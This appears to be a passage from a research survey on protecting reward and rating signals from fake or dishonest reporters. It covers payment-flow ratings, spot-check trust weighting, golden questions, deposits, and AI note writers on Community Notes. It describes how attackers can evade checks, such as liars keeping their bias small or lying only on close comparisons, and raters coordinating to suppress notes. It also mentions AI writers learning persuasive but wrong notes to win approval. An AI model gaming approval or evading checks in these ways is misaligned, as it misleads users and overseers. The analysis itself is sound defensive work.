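In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) propose using the payments themselves instead of ratings. They did the work at Circle, which has an interest in the result because it issues USDC, the digital dollar used for most of these payments. They describe voluntary ratings as rare, with fewer than 4,000 in total, but that seems to be the number of reviewers in the study by Xiong and colleagues, who counted about 155,000 ratings.

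The data cover 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, made over 157 days in 2026 through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for online services. The median payment was one cent. To rate a service provider for a particular buyer, Anduin follows payments outward from that buyer.

1. It finds the providers that the buyer has already paid.
2. It finds other customers of those providers.
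3. It finds new providers that those customers have also paid.
4. It rates each new provider by the largest flow that can reach it from the buyer along these links, where each link can carry only as much as the payments between its two ends.

The other customers are the reporters here, and their payments are the reports. Suppose the buyer has paid a familiar provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to that provider and $8 to a new one, and another has paid $1 to each. The buyer's link to the familiar provider has a capacity of 4, which limits the flow, so the new provider's rating is 4. An amplified version multiplies the capacity of that link by the number of customers who have paid both providers. There are two such customers, so the capacity rises to 8, and so does the new provider's rating.

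Fake customers can pay a fake provider any amount and lose only the transaction fees, because the attacker receives the money. But the flow can reach the fake customers only through their payments to providers the buyer already uses. Ramji and colleagues prove that a fake provider's rating can't exceed the total of those payments, however many accounts the attacker has. A rating of 100 therefore requires $100 in payments to honest providers.

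The test covered 813 buyers who each paid a new provider in the month after the ratings were calculated. The table gives the share of buyers whose next new provider was ranked first, and the cost of moving a fake provider up the list for all 813.

| Ranking by | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by customers in common | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
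| Number of customers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Basic flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified version predicted buyers' choices about as well as counting the customers in common, but faking first place cost 23 times as much. The basic version predicted poorly because it often gave several providers the same top rating. Overall usage was expensive to fake only at the very top, where an attacker would have needed about 12.8 million payments.

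The cost of $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in the previous 90 days. An attacker who targets one valuable buyer pays much less. Reaching first place for the biggest spender cost $291, or 2.3% of that buyer's spending. The real cost may be lower, because the calculation counts payments to honest providers as losses, although the attacker receives services it might be able to use or resell.

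The test measured what buyers paid for next, not whether they were satisfied. About half of the buyer-provider pairs had only one payment between them, so many payments may have been for trials that went badly. The proof also assumes that no honest customer has ever paid the attacker's provider, so it doesn't cover a provider that serves people well for months and then starts cheating them. That provider's rating would still include the payments it earned honestly.

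Newcomers have the same problem under this rule as under the others. A buyer sees no rating for a new provider until a customer who shares a provider with the buyer tries it, and a buyer who has never paid a provider sees no ratings at all. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list, so someone still has to decide which providers to trust first.

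## Checking reports against independent evidence

A spot check compares a report with evidence that doesn't come from the reporters. For example, a developer can run a program that the reporters praised, or ask a trusted expert to grade a few answers. Checking every report is usually impractical, but a few checks can show which reporters to trust, and no number of fake accounts can change the result of a check.

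### Epistemic Source Alignment

Ghasemi and Crowley propose Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), an algorithm that uses spot checks to set trust weights. All reporters start with equal weights that add up to 1. The algorithm then repeats five steps.

1. The agent takes an action, and each reporter *m* sends a report *y*ₘ on it.
2. With a fixed probability, 10% in the experiments, the algorithm checks the action and obtains a value *z*. If there is no check, it goes straight to step 5.
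3. It calculates each reporter's loss, which is the distance between the report and the check.
4. It cuts each weight according to the loss, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The agent receives the weighted mean of the reports as its reward and updates its policy as usual.

Before rescaling, the cut in step 4 is

$$w_m \leftarrow w_m \, e^{-\eta\,|y_m - z|}$$

where the learning rate η sets how severe it is. The value *z* changes only the weights and never enters the reward itself. Ghasemi and Crowley therefore hope to use checks that are much simpler than the true reward, such as a safety rule or a known fact.

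In the A/B example with ten honest reporters and forty fakes, the fakes report 0 for A and 1 for B. If the checks are exact and all fall on A, the honest reporters have no loss and the fakes have a loss of 0.8. With η set to 0.5, each check then multiplies the fakes' weight by *e*^(−0.4), or about 0.67, relative to the honest reporters' weight.

| Checks | Fakes' share of the weight | Reward for A | Reward for B |
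|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 55% | 0.36 | 0.77 |
| 6 | 27% | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 20% | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 12 | 3% | 0.77 | 0.52 |

After seven checks, A has the higher reward again. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because ESA checks the action the agent has just taken, and at first the fakes steer the agent towards B, where their loss is only 0.5. If all the checks fell on B, it would take 11. In the version for simple choices, the agent also averages all the rewards it has received for an action, so the early false rewards fade slowly.

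Ghasemi and Crowley prove a general bound. Let γ be the margin by which the expected loss of the most accurate liar exceeds that of the least accurate honest reporter. After *t* checks, the liars' total weight is at most

$$W_{\text{liars}}(t) \leq \frac{N_{\text{liars}}}{N_{\text{honest}}}\; e^{-\eta\gamma t}$$

because each check shrinks the ratio of the liars' weight to the honest reporters' weight by a factor of at least *e*^(ηγ). Extra fakes therefore don't help the attacker much. In the example, 400 fakes would last for 13 checks on A and 4,000 would last for 18, whereas a median fails as soon as the fakes make up half the accounts. The guarantee depends entirely on γ being above zero.

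### What the experiments checked

The three main experiments all had 80% biased reporters.

| Test | What the biased reporters did | Other methods | ESA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with lava | Gave 10 points for a worthless "candy" square, and −1 instead of −50 for lava | Mean and median both led the agent to the candy | Cut off the biased reporters and recovered the intended behaviour |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Penalised all movement | With the mean, the robot learned to stand still | The robot hopped at a speed above 2.0, about as well as one trained on the true reward |
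| Repeated choice among ten actions | Favoured wrong actions | Mean and Dawid-Skene lost true reward at a constant rate | Losses grew more and more slowly |

In another comparison, an agent that imitated the majority earned about 0.94, while ESA earned about 2.13. ESA also kept its advantage in the ten-action test when Ghasemi and Crowley added a lot of noise to the checks.

These are good results, but they depend on what the checks measured. In the grid, a check could expose a reporter only when the agent stepped into lava. The biased reporters were wrong about lava by 49 points, so ESA cut their weight by a factor of about 40 billion after a single check. But they didn't need to lie about lava to send the agent to the candy. If they had reported −50 for lava like everyone else, they would have had no loss and kept 80% of the weight. The reward for the candy would have stayed at about 8,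 and the agent would probably have gone for it, as it did with the mean.

For the Hopper test, the paper's settings list gives the true reward as the check signal, but the text describes a cruder test of whether the robot moves when it makes an effort. If the signal is the true reward, checking 10% of 50,000 steps gives about 5,000 exact measurements of it. Developers who could measure the true reward that often might not need the reporters.

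When every reporter was biased, ESA failed along with the other methods. The paper claims that ESA identifies all the reporters as untrustworthy and that their weights fall to zero. The weights can't all fall to zero in the published algorithm, because step 4 rescales them to add up to 1. If every reporter lies, ESA follows whichever one lies least on the checked items.

### Small lies and honest noise

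Liars could also keep their weight by lying less. If the checks have an average error of σ, a reporter who always states the true reward has an average loss of σ. A liar whose reports are off by δ has an average loss of at least δ − σ. The liar therefore does worse than the honest reporter whenever δ is above 2σ, and must reduce its bias to 2σ or less to keep its weight. In a simulation where liars adjusted their bias to regain influence, the bias fell to nearly zero.

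Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that a liar who survives is no longer effectively adversarial. But if σ is 0.1, the theorem doesn't rule out a bias of 0.2, and reporters with that bias could give 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is enough to reverse the choice. The theorem doesn't show that such liars would keep their weight, since smaller lies can also raise a reporter's loss, though more slowly.

The proof also leaves out the honest reporters' own noise, although the paper's model includes it. Suppose ten honest reporters are right on average, but each report is off by 0.25, too high as often as too low. Ten fakes always report 0.6 for A and 0.7 for B, which is off by only 0.2. With equal weights, the rewards average 0.7 for A and 0.6 for B, and the agent learns A. With exact checks and η at 0.5, each check raises the fakes' weight by 2.5% relative to the honest reporters'. After 44 checks,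 the fakes have just over three quarters of the weight and the agent learns B, so the checks leave it worse off.

The problem is scoring each report by the size of its error. If developers instead compared a reporter's average report on A with the average check on A, honest errors would cancel out, but fake reports would still average 0.2 too low. They would have to do this separately for each action, because the fake reports' errors on A and B also cancel each other. This is harder with a language model, which seldom gives exactly the same answer twice. The developers would have to group similar answers, and a liar could exploit a badly chosen grouping.

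### Checks that reporters can't recognise

The lava example shows what reporters can do if they know where the checks are. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies how to hide checks from annotators paid to compare answers. A golden question is a comparison with a known answer that the developers mix in with the ordinary ones. It needs a clear answer, because careful annotators and guessers would look much the same on a question that splits people evenly. It also has to look like the other questions, or annotators could answer it carefully and guess on the rest.

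One method uses a reward model to predict people's choices and picks the comparisons where the prediction is furthest from 50%. Experts can then remove unsuitable ones. In most of the six datasets tested, the model's predictions matched the recorded human choice in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons it was most certain about.

Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 annotators on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. They compared golden questions with a common survey check in which people are told to pick a certain option. With either type, annotators who got all the test questions right were more accurate on the rest of the task than those who got one wrong, and the difference was larger with golden questions. So golden questions are better at identifying careful annotators, though this comparison doesn't show that they make annotators more careful.

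Golden questions are less suited to catching deliberate liars. A liar can answer every clear comparison honestly and lie only about the close ones, which never become golden questions. Close choices are also where a few false votes change what the agent learns. To catch such a liar, developers have to wait until the reports are in, then check a random selection of ordinary items, including hard ones.

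### A few trusted ratings against a dishonest majority

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, show how much random checks of this kind can achieve. In their model, a manager looks for the best items in a large collection. At least a share α of the raters is reliable, but the manager doesn't know which ones. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable raters behave. In outline, the method has four steps.

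1. Each rater scores a random selection of items.
2. The manager then scores a few random items. Nobody can tailor their reports to these items, because the reports are already in.
3. The algorithm looks for large groups of raters who favour the same items. The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form a group that contains at least a share α of all raters. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size.
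4. The manager trusts the group that agrees best with the manager's own scores.

With ten honest reporters and forty fakes, α is 0.2, so there are at most five groups to test. If the honest group agrees with the manager on 90% of items and each of the others on 60%, forty trusted ratings would identify the honest group more than 99% of the time, whether it had ten members or ten thousand. Without any trusted ratings, the manager could not tell from the scores which group was honest if fewer than half the raters were reliable, because the attacker could copy the reliable raters' pattern of scores and apply it to a shuffled list of items. Majority voting among vantage points, as in the theorem by Everitt and colleagues, has the same limit.

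Finding the groups is the hard part because each rater scores so few items that two raters may have none in common. The algorithm fills in the gaps by looking for a table of favourites with few distinct patterns, then averages the rows that best match the manager's scores. It also limits how many favourites each rater can have, so that a spammer can't gain influence by giving top marks to half the collection.

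Let β be the share of items that the manager wants, and ε the acceptable loss in their average quality. When there are as many raters as items, the method succeeds with a probability of at least 99% if each rater scores *k* items and the manager scores *k*₀, where, up to constant factors,

$$k \geq \frac{1}{\beta\,\alpha^3\,\epsilon^4}, \qquad k_0 \geq \frac{\log\!\big(1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)\big)}{\beta\,\epsilon^2}$$

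The number of items that the manager and each rater must score does not grow with the size of the collection. For a collection of a million items, with α at 0.2, β and ε at 0.1, and the constants taken as 1, the manager would have to score about 6,200 items. But each rater would have to score 12.5 million, which is more than the collection contains. Steinhardt and colleagues say that the raters' number can probably be reduced, and the formula they hope for would give about 1,600. For now, the theorem shows that the manager's workload can be small, but it does little to show whether the whole method is practical.

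It also rests on several assumptions.

- Reliable raters make independent errors. AI judges that share mistakes would violate this.
- If the manager thinks one item is much better than another, reliable raters think so too. They can be harsher or more lenient than the manager. They can even be rather inaccurate, but if they match the manager's yes-or-no verdicts only 60% of the time, the guaranteed loss is six times as large.
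- The manager has a lower limit for α. When an attacker opens ten times as many accounts, α falls by up to a factor of ten and the raters' workload rises by up to a factor of a thousand. The manager's own workload hardly changes.

An attacker with a narrow aim could still succeed, because the guarantee covers only average quality. If ε is 0.1, a tenth of the selected items could be worthless, and all of them could be about one company's products.

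The manager's scores also define what counts as good. In matters of taste, the method would find the people who share the manager's taste and ignore equally honest people whose taste differs.

### How often to check

Catching liars afterwards is one use of checks. They can also deter people from lying at all, if the penalty is high enough. Suppose that a lie is worth *g* to the reporter if nobody notices it, and costs *L* if somebody does. If a check takes place with probability *p* and always exposes the lie, the reporter's expected gain is (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*. Lying doesn't pay when this is zero or less, which means

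$$p \geq \frac{g}{g + L}$$

If the penalty for being caught is nine times the gain from lying, checking 10% of reports is enough to deter it. If the penalty is 99 times the gain, 1% is enough. Checks that expose only half of the lies they examine have to be done twice as often. The rate also has to be slightly higher, *g*/*L* (the gain divided by the penalty), if the liar keeps the gain after being caught. That could well happen here, because the learning agent may have learned from the false report before anyone checks it.

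Developers can save work by checking some reports more often than others. In product reviews, for example, a false "good" might be worth $1 to the reviewer and a false "bad" only 10 cents. With a penalty of $9, developers would have to check 10% of the "good" reports but only about 1% of the "bad" ones to cancel the expected gain from lying. *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems* (2019) studies courses where students grade each other and a teaching assistant checks some of the grades, with a probability that depends on what the students reported. Grading an assignment once lets the assistant check every student who graded it, so the probability that the assistant has to grade it is the highest that any of those students requires, not the sum.

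People who know that there is a test may also adjust their effort to it. Liu and colleagues analyse a contract that pays a bonus to annotators who do well enough on *n* golden questions. If annotators always worked equally hard, adding questions would make wrong decisions about the bonus exponentially rarer. But a more precise test also lets annotators work only just hard enough to pass, so some of them still fail by chance. The company's shortfall, compared with a contract where it could observe effort directly, therefore shrinks only in proportion to

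$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Using 400 golden questions instead of 100 cuts it by a little more than half. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, or up to a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a smaller set.

### Disposable accounts and deposits

The deterrence formula assumes that the reporter can't avoid the penalty. A reporter who can abandon a bad record and open a new account loses at most the cost of the new account. If a lie is worth $1 and a new account costs 5 cents, *L* is 5 cents. Developers then have to check at least 95% of reports, so they hardly rely on the reporters.

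A deposit restores the penalty, because the reporter loses the money whatever name they use next. To deter a lie worth *g* at a checking rate of *p*, the deposit *D* has to satisfy

$$D \geq g\,\frac{1 - p}{p}$$

which is nine times the value of the lie at a rate of 10%, and 19 times at 5%. Honest reporters eventually get their money back, but they have to be able to spare it in the meantime. They also bear the cost of mistaken checks. If a $9 deposit is at stake on each report, developers check 10% of reports and 2% of checks wrongly condemn an honest reporter, each honest report costs its author 1.8 cents on average. The developers would have to pay at least that much more to keep honest people.

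*SYLVA* (Zhao, 2026) describes a market for AI agents with deposits of this kind. Different providers carry out the steps of a task, such as converting a currency or calculating the tax on an invoice. They face a temptation similar to that of agents judging a learning agent, because the customer can't easily tell which step went wrong. In the version on Starknet Sepolia, a test blockchain, a provider deposits 2 tokens and earns 0.02 per step. Each proven fault costs the provider 0.5 tokens, equal to the fees for 25 steps, and the system suspends the provider once less than 0.5 remains. In the simulations, a fault cost the fees for eight steps.

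The design includes random checks on 5% to 10% of steps. If a false answer gains the provider one fee and a check always exposes it, the formula requires a checking rate of 4% with the test blockchain's penalty of 25 fees and 11% with the simulations' penalty of eight. Random checks alone would therefore be enough on the test blockchain but not quite enough in the simulations. Customers can also dispute a failed task, which raises the chance of getting caught. If a false answer gained the provider ten fees, the required rates would be 29% and 56%.

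Providers can also decline a step without losing any of their deposit. In the simulations, success adds 1 to the score that decides how much work a provider gets, failure subtracts 0.6 and declining adds 0.08. On average, attempting a step therefore adds more to the score than declining it only if the chance of success is above 42.5%. The same option would be useful for honest reporters who can't judge an answer, since penalties for errors are easier to accept when reporters aren't also penalized for being unsure.

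Zhao tested parts of the design. In a simulation with 64 agents, traffic to providers of plausible false answers fell to 5% after an average of 172 rounds with random checks and 384 without them, though the second figure varied widely between runs. When the providers used a real language model, the averages were 60 and 67, too close to tell apart. The simulated checks had access to the correct results, so they provided independent evidence.

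None of this tests deterrence. The providers that gave false answers were set up to do so and couldn't respond to the penalty, and Zhao describes no test where a provider returned under a new name after losing its deposit. Zhao also claims that a 1% charge on every payment makes it unprofitable for fake accounts to trade with each other, but the simulation of such accounts charged them 20% of the standard fee. At 1%, a thousand fake sales at the standard fee would cost 0.2 tokens plus transaction costs, less than the penalty for one fault. The market probably gets more protection from ignoring star ratings and choosing providers by whether customers accepted the finished work.

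The version on the blockchain settles disputed steps by a vote among providers, not by checking independent evidence. At least three other providers repeat the step, and the accused provider loses part of its deposit if two thirds of them agree on a different answer. Zhao demonstrated one such penalty. An attacker who controlled enough of these providers could make an honest provider lose money, and would receive that money if the attacker were also the customer. Honest providers can also cause an unfair penalty. When a tax rule changes, the first provider to apply the new rule may face three others who still apply the old one. Zhao acknowledges that the vote then lags until more of them update or decline the step, so the first provider could lose part of its deposit despite being correct.

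## AI note writers judged by Community Notes raters

Community Notes combines several of these mechanisms in public. Volunteers on X write short notes that add context to misleading posts, other volunteers rate the notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to select the notes X shows to everyone. AI systems have also been able to write notes since September 2025, but only people can rate notes. The ratings serve as reports on the AI writers, and the operator has trained at least one AI writer on them.

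### How the algorithm scores a note

A rater can call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). If X averaged these numbers, the political side with more raters could get its own notes shown. The algorithm uses matrix factorisation instead, which explains each rating by a few hidden numbers for the rater and the note. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the formula for rater *u* and note *n*:

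$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The two *f* terms place the rater and the note on a single scale, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ, accounts for the rest of the rating. The basic rule is to show a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

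The algorithm places raters on a scale using only their ratings. It finds the positions that best fit all the ratings, which puts people who usually disagree at opposite ends. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) notes that the scale closely follows left-right politics in practice.

Suppose 16 raters sit at +1 and four at −1, and that μ + *i*ᵤ is 0.3 for all of them.

| Note | "Helpful" at +1 | "Helpful" at −1 | Overall | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Shown? |
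|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16 of 16 | 0 of 4 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.50 | No |
| Second | 12 of 16 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.45 | 0 | Yes |

The first note has more support, but the raters' politics explain most of it.

The real algorithm also penalises large values, which pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, write a note's score as a fraction. The numerator is the sum of what remains of each rating after subtracting the other terms, and the denominator is the number of ratings plus a constant. If the constant were 5 and the average remainder were 0.5, a note would score 0.33 after 10 ratings and 0.40 after 20.

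This formula gives every rater the same trust weight. A separate filter removes anyone whose ratings match the algorithm's own verdicts less than two thirds of the time, so a rater's weight is effectively one or zero. The penalty also pulls new raters towards the middle of the political scale. Goyal and colleagues point out that the algorithm then treats them as neutral, and neutral raters affect a note's score most. New raters therefore tend to start with strong influence rather than having to earn it.

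### Training on community feedback

In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF), a three-step method for training AI writers on these ratings. Several of them worked for X.

1. Train a reward model on past ratings to predict how various kinds of people would rate a new note.
2. Calculate from these predictions the score *i*ₙ that the note could expect.
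3. Use that score as the reward for training the writer.

A note that only one side likes would earn little reward. Li and colleagues warned that a writer trained on this score alone could settle on one bland style, and suggested an extra reward for novelty. They also warned that it could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong. The paper sets out a research agenda and tests none of this. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations of scientific papers.)

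It isn't publicly known whether any AI note writer on X uses RLCF. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest one, the Community Writer, as it stood in June 2026. Miller, Baxter and their colleagues all work for SpaceXAI, which operates Community Notes. One of the writer's two language models, CN Grok, had extra training on Community Notes data to make it write notes people find helpful. The paper doesn't say whether that training used reinforcement learning.

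| Part | Use of ratings | Task |
|---|---|---|
| CN Grok | Trained on Community Notes data | Researches and writes notes |
| Grok 4.20 | No such training described; follows a detailed prompt | Researches and writes notes |
| Notable Post Model | Trained on which posts received a helpful note | Picks posts to work on |
| ClaimOpinion | Trained on raters' tags and notes' outcomes | Picks the best of up to three drafts from each model |
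| Helpfulness Rejector | Trained on Community Notes data | Blocks drafts that raters would probably not find helpful |
| Recent Context Rejector | Reads 200 recent outcomes in its prompt | Blocks drafts that repeat past mistakes |
| Screenshot Rejector | None described | Compares drafts on posts with media against screenshots of their sources |
| Revision Rejector | None described | Blocks second attempts that add little |
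| Deletion Model | Trained on early ratings and final outcomes | Withdraws notes that are doing badly, after as few as three ratings |

CN Grok is the only model known to have been trained on ratings to change how it writes. The other trained parts choose posts, filter drafts or delete notes. Filtering drafts also favours whatever raters approve of, as best-of-*n* selection does, because X receives only the drafts with the best predicted ratings.

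### Entry tests and the quota

Outside developers can also run AI writers, and the Community Writer has to follow the same rules. A new writer has to pass three tests on its 50 latest submissions before raters see any of its notes.

- At least 95% must have working links.
- A classifier for harassment and abuse must clear at least 98%.
- ClaimOpinion must score at least 30% of them above the bottom fifth of past helpful notes, and no more than 30% below the bottom twentieth.

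None of these tests checks whether a note is true. Of 65 accounts that started, 32 passed and went on to publish notes.

After that, X limits how many notes a writer can submit per day according to its hit rate:

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{\text{helpful} - \text{not helpful}}{\text{helpful} + \text{not helpful} + \text{undecided}}$$

A hit rate of 10% allows a writer 50 notes a day, and 20% allows the maximum of 500. If 200 notes end up as 30 helpful, 10 not helpful and 160 undecided, the hit rate is (30 − 10)/200, or 10%. With 45 helpful and 5 not helpful, it would be 20%, and the writer could submit ten times as many notes. Among human writers' notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% end up helpful and 9.0% not helpful. An AI writer with that record would have a hit rate of 1.4% and could submit about five notes a day.

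The quota doesn't train any model, but it gives developers a strong reason to tune their writers for raters' approval. It also rewards quick deletion, because a deleted note counts only in the denominator, while a rejected note is also subtracted from the numerator.

### What the writers achieved

From 2 to 29 June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the helpful ones, while receiving 22% of raters' ratings. Its share of ratings was low partly because weak notes were deleted early. AI and human writers often covered different posts. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note by a person and 30% had no note by an AI. The operator's staff reported these figures, but the ratings and the writer's code are public.

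Two university studies are more independent, though four of their authors worked with X staff on the 2025 proposal. In one, Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, but right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

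Of the AI notes, 13% earned "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human notes. X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes arrived later and received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a higher average score than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, studied a feature in which Grok drafts a note, raters score it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. The feedback changes the note's text but not the model. They analysed 19,146 versions of these notes, using AI models to sort the suggestions and judge which Grok adopted.

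Grok adopted 38% of the suggestions that criticised a source but only about 1% of those that expressed a value judgement. On average, final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes revised more often gained more. Scores rose most after Grok adopted suggestions that challenged a claim, commented on whether the post needed a note, or edited the wording. But only 41% of the people who rated a first version also rated the second, so some of the change may be due to different raters rather than better notes.

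Only 1.8% of these notes reached helpful status and were shown to the public, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. Half of these notes had five raters or fewer, barely enough for the algorithm to score a note.

### Approval and accuracy

All of these results measure approval. A writer tuned to raters' approval becomes more accurate only as far as raters notice its errors.

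Suppose 70% of raters find an accurate note helpful. A second note is more persuasive but contains an error. Raters who notice the error don't find the second note helpful, but 90% of the others do. If 20% of raters notice, 72% find the wrong note helpful, so training and filtering favour it over the accurate one. If 30% notice, only 63% find it helpful, and the accurate note is favoured instead. The two notes get equal ratings when about 22% of raters notice the error.

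Requiring agreement between the two sides helps when one side is keen to find a note's mistake, but if both sides miss it, their shared approval raises the note's helpfulness score, *i*ₙ.

The Screenshot Rejector is a partial safeguard because it compares some drafts with their sources instead of predicting ratings. But Miller and colleagues don't measure how often the Community Writer's notes are true. They cite a 2024 study by Allen and colleagues, which found that 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. People wrote those notes before any AI writer had been tuned to the ratings, so somebody would need to repeat the check on a random sample of recent AI notes.

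### Raters who suppress notes

Truong and colleagues ran the open-source algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. Even when every rater was honest, it typically failed to publish 40% or more of the helpful notes. The researchers then added bad raters who marked down any note they considered good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published none of the helpful notes.

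A few hostile raters can keep a note from being shown because they only have to push its score below the threshold. The second note in the example above has an average rating of 0.75 and a score of 0.45. If 7% of its raters are hostile and spread across both sides, the average falls to just under 0.70 and the score to just under 0.40, so X doesn't show it.

Bad raters who targeted only one side's notes could suppress all of them once they made up about 20% of raters, and the other side's notes were unaffected. When honest raters were polarised or chose notes by political side, bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes with as few as 5% of raters. The filter failed at these levels because the bad raters had changed the verdicts it uses to judge raters.

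Goyal and colleagues propose giving each rater a weight ρ:

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u\, i_n + f_u f_n$$

The algorithm estimates ρ from how closely a rater's past ratings follow the notes' scores, after allowing for leniency and politics, so a partisan gains no weight by being perfectly predictable. But the scores come from the same raters, so ρ still measures agreement among raters, not agreement with outside evidence.

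They tested the idea on 45 million real ratings from May to October 2024. In the first test, they picked between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 most active raters and replaced their ratings. A third of these corrupted raters voted purely by political side, a third voted at random and a third always voted "helpful". In at least 95% of random pairs of one honest and one corrupted rater, the honest one had the higher weight. This held even when 58% of the active raters were corrupted, probably because the corrupted raters didn't agree with one another and so couldn't form a false consensus. The corrupted raters still kept about half the normal weight or a little more.

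In the second test, of coordinated ratings, the researchers formed 100 groups of raters with real rating histories, each group from one political side. Every member of a group gave the lowest rating to the same set of well-rated notes from the other side. The table shows the average squared shift in the targeted notes' scores, measured in standard deviations.

| Raters and target notes per group | Present scoring | With rater weights | Reduction |
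|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 8% |
| 20 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 29% |
| 40 | 0.235 | 0.144 | 39% |
| 80 | 0.329 | 0.226 | 31% |

Squaring exaggerates the improvement. In the largest attack, the typical shift fell 17%, from about 0.57 standard deviations to 0.48. The study doesn't report how many notes would have dropped below the threshold. Every target already had at least 200 ratings, and a new note with ten would be much easier to push below the threshold. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could rate honestly to build up weight and then use it against a few targets.

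None of these simulations included AI writers that learn from the ratings. If a group kept blocking notes on one party's posts, the Notable Post Model could learn that such posts rarely get a helpful note, and the Community Writer would then stop writing about them. Truong and colleagues suggest watching for a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published, but this signal would weaken if the writer stopped proposing those notes.

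## What still works when the reward is not fixed

Most of the defences so far judge a report by its distance from a true reward that is the same for everyone and does not change. Lambert connects this assumption with the von Neumann-Morgenstern utility theorem, a result in decision theory that lets designers describe one individual's consistent preferences as a number to maximise. When the reward changes, there is no such number to compare reports with. Reporters can still lie about their preferences, but their lies are much harder to detect.

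### Reporters who want different things

In the earlier example, six reporters value A at 1.0 and B at 0.3, while four value A at 0.5 and B at 0.8. A score of 0.5 for A is honest if it comes from one of the four, but false if it comes from one of the six. Collecting more reports shows how common each taste is, but not whether a particular score is honest.

Trust weights can do harm here. Suppose the developers use Epistemic Source Alignment with a learning rate of 0.5, and the spot checks are grades from an expert who has the same taste as the four. Each check then cuts the weight of the six by 22% relative to the four. After ten checks, the six's share of the weight has fallen from 60% to 11%, and the agent learns B. If the expert had shared the taste of the six, the four's share would have fallen from 40% to 5%. The choice of expert therefore decides what the agent learns, even though nobody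 lies.

Asking people the same question twice doesn't expose liars, because a liar with a fixed aim gives the same answer every time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest person who prefers A by 0.3 repeats their answer only 51% of the time.

Spot checks remain useful for facts. If a reporter says that a broken program runs, a test can show the mistake, whatever the reporter's taste. But being right about programs is no reason to give a reporter's taste in prose more weight.

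Another option is to learn a separate reward for each person instead of combining their reports. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) uses a dataset of 1,500 people in which one user can score an answer 85 and another can score it 40. A small network learns which of several models' answers each user will like. Someone who lies to such a system mostly worsens their own results. Separate rewards don't help when one decision has to serve everyone, such as whether to show a Community Note. A strategyproof rule could remove the gain from lying about that decision while reducing the average reward, but the designers would still have to choose whose interests it serves.

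### Wants that change by themselves

Suppose the value of A drops from 0.8 to 0.3 for everyone, perhaps because people have grown tired of it, while B stays at 0.5. The agent should now do B. Two of the ten reporters score A again and give it 0.3, but the other eight scores on file are still 0.8. The median stays at 0.8 and the mean falls only to 0.7, so the agent keeps doing A. It switches to B after six new scores if it uses the median, or seven if it uses the mean.

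Until then, the two early reporters look like liars, and a rule that weights people by agreement cuts their influence just when they have something new to report. Old checks are worse, because they can keep the agent on A even after nearly everyone has sent a new score. Suppose nine reporters now give A 0.3, one still gives it 0.8, and the developers keep reusing an expert's grade of 0.8 from last year. If all ten start with equal weights, eight checks against that old grade give the outdated reporter 45% of the weight. The reward for A is then 0.53, and the agent goes back to A.

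Replacing the old grade stops the damage but doesn't undo it. If all ten reporters then give A 0.3, each further check adds the same loss to all of them and leaves their relative weights unchanged. The nine would still have too little influence over other questions. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that a reporter's reliability can drift, but their weight update has no step that reduces the effect of old losses.

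Reward models have a similar problem with old comparisons. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) explains that direct preference optimisation and related methods assume a fixed reward, so they treat a real change of preference as noise in the labels. With the values above, people choose A over B 57% of the time before the change and 45% afterwards. If half of 1,000 comparisons are old and half are new, about 512 favour A, and the model learns that A is slightly better. The new comparisons have to make up about 60% of the data before the model scores B higher.

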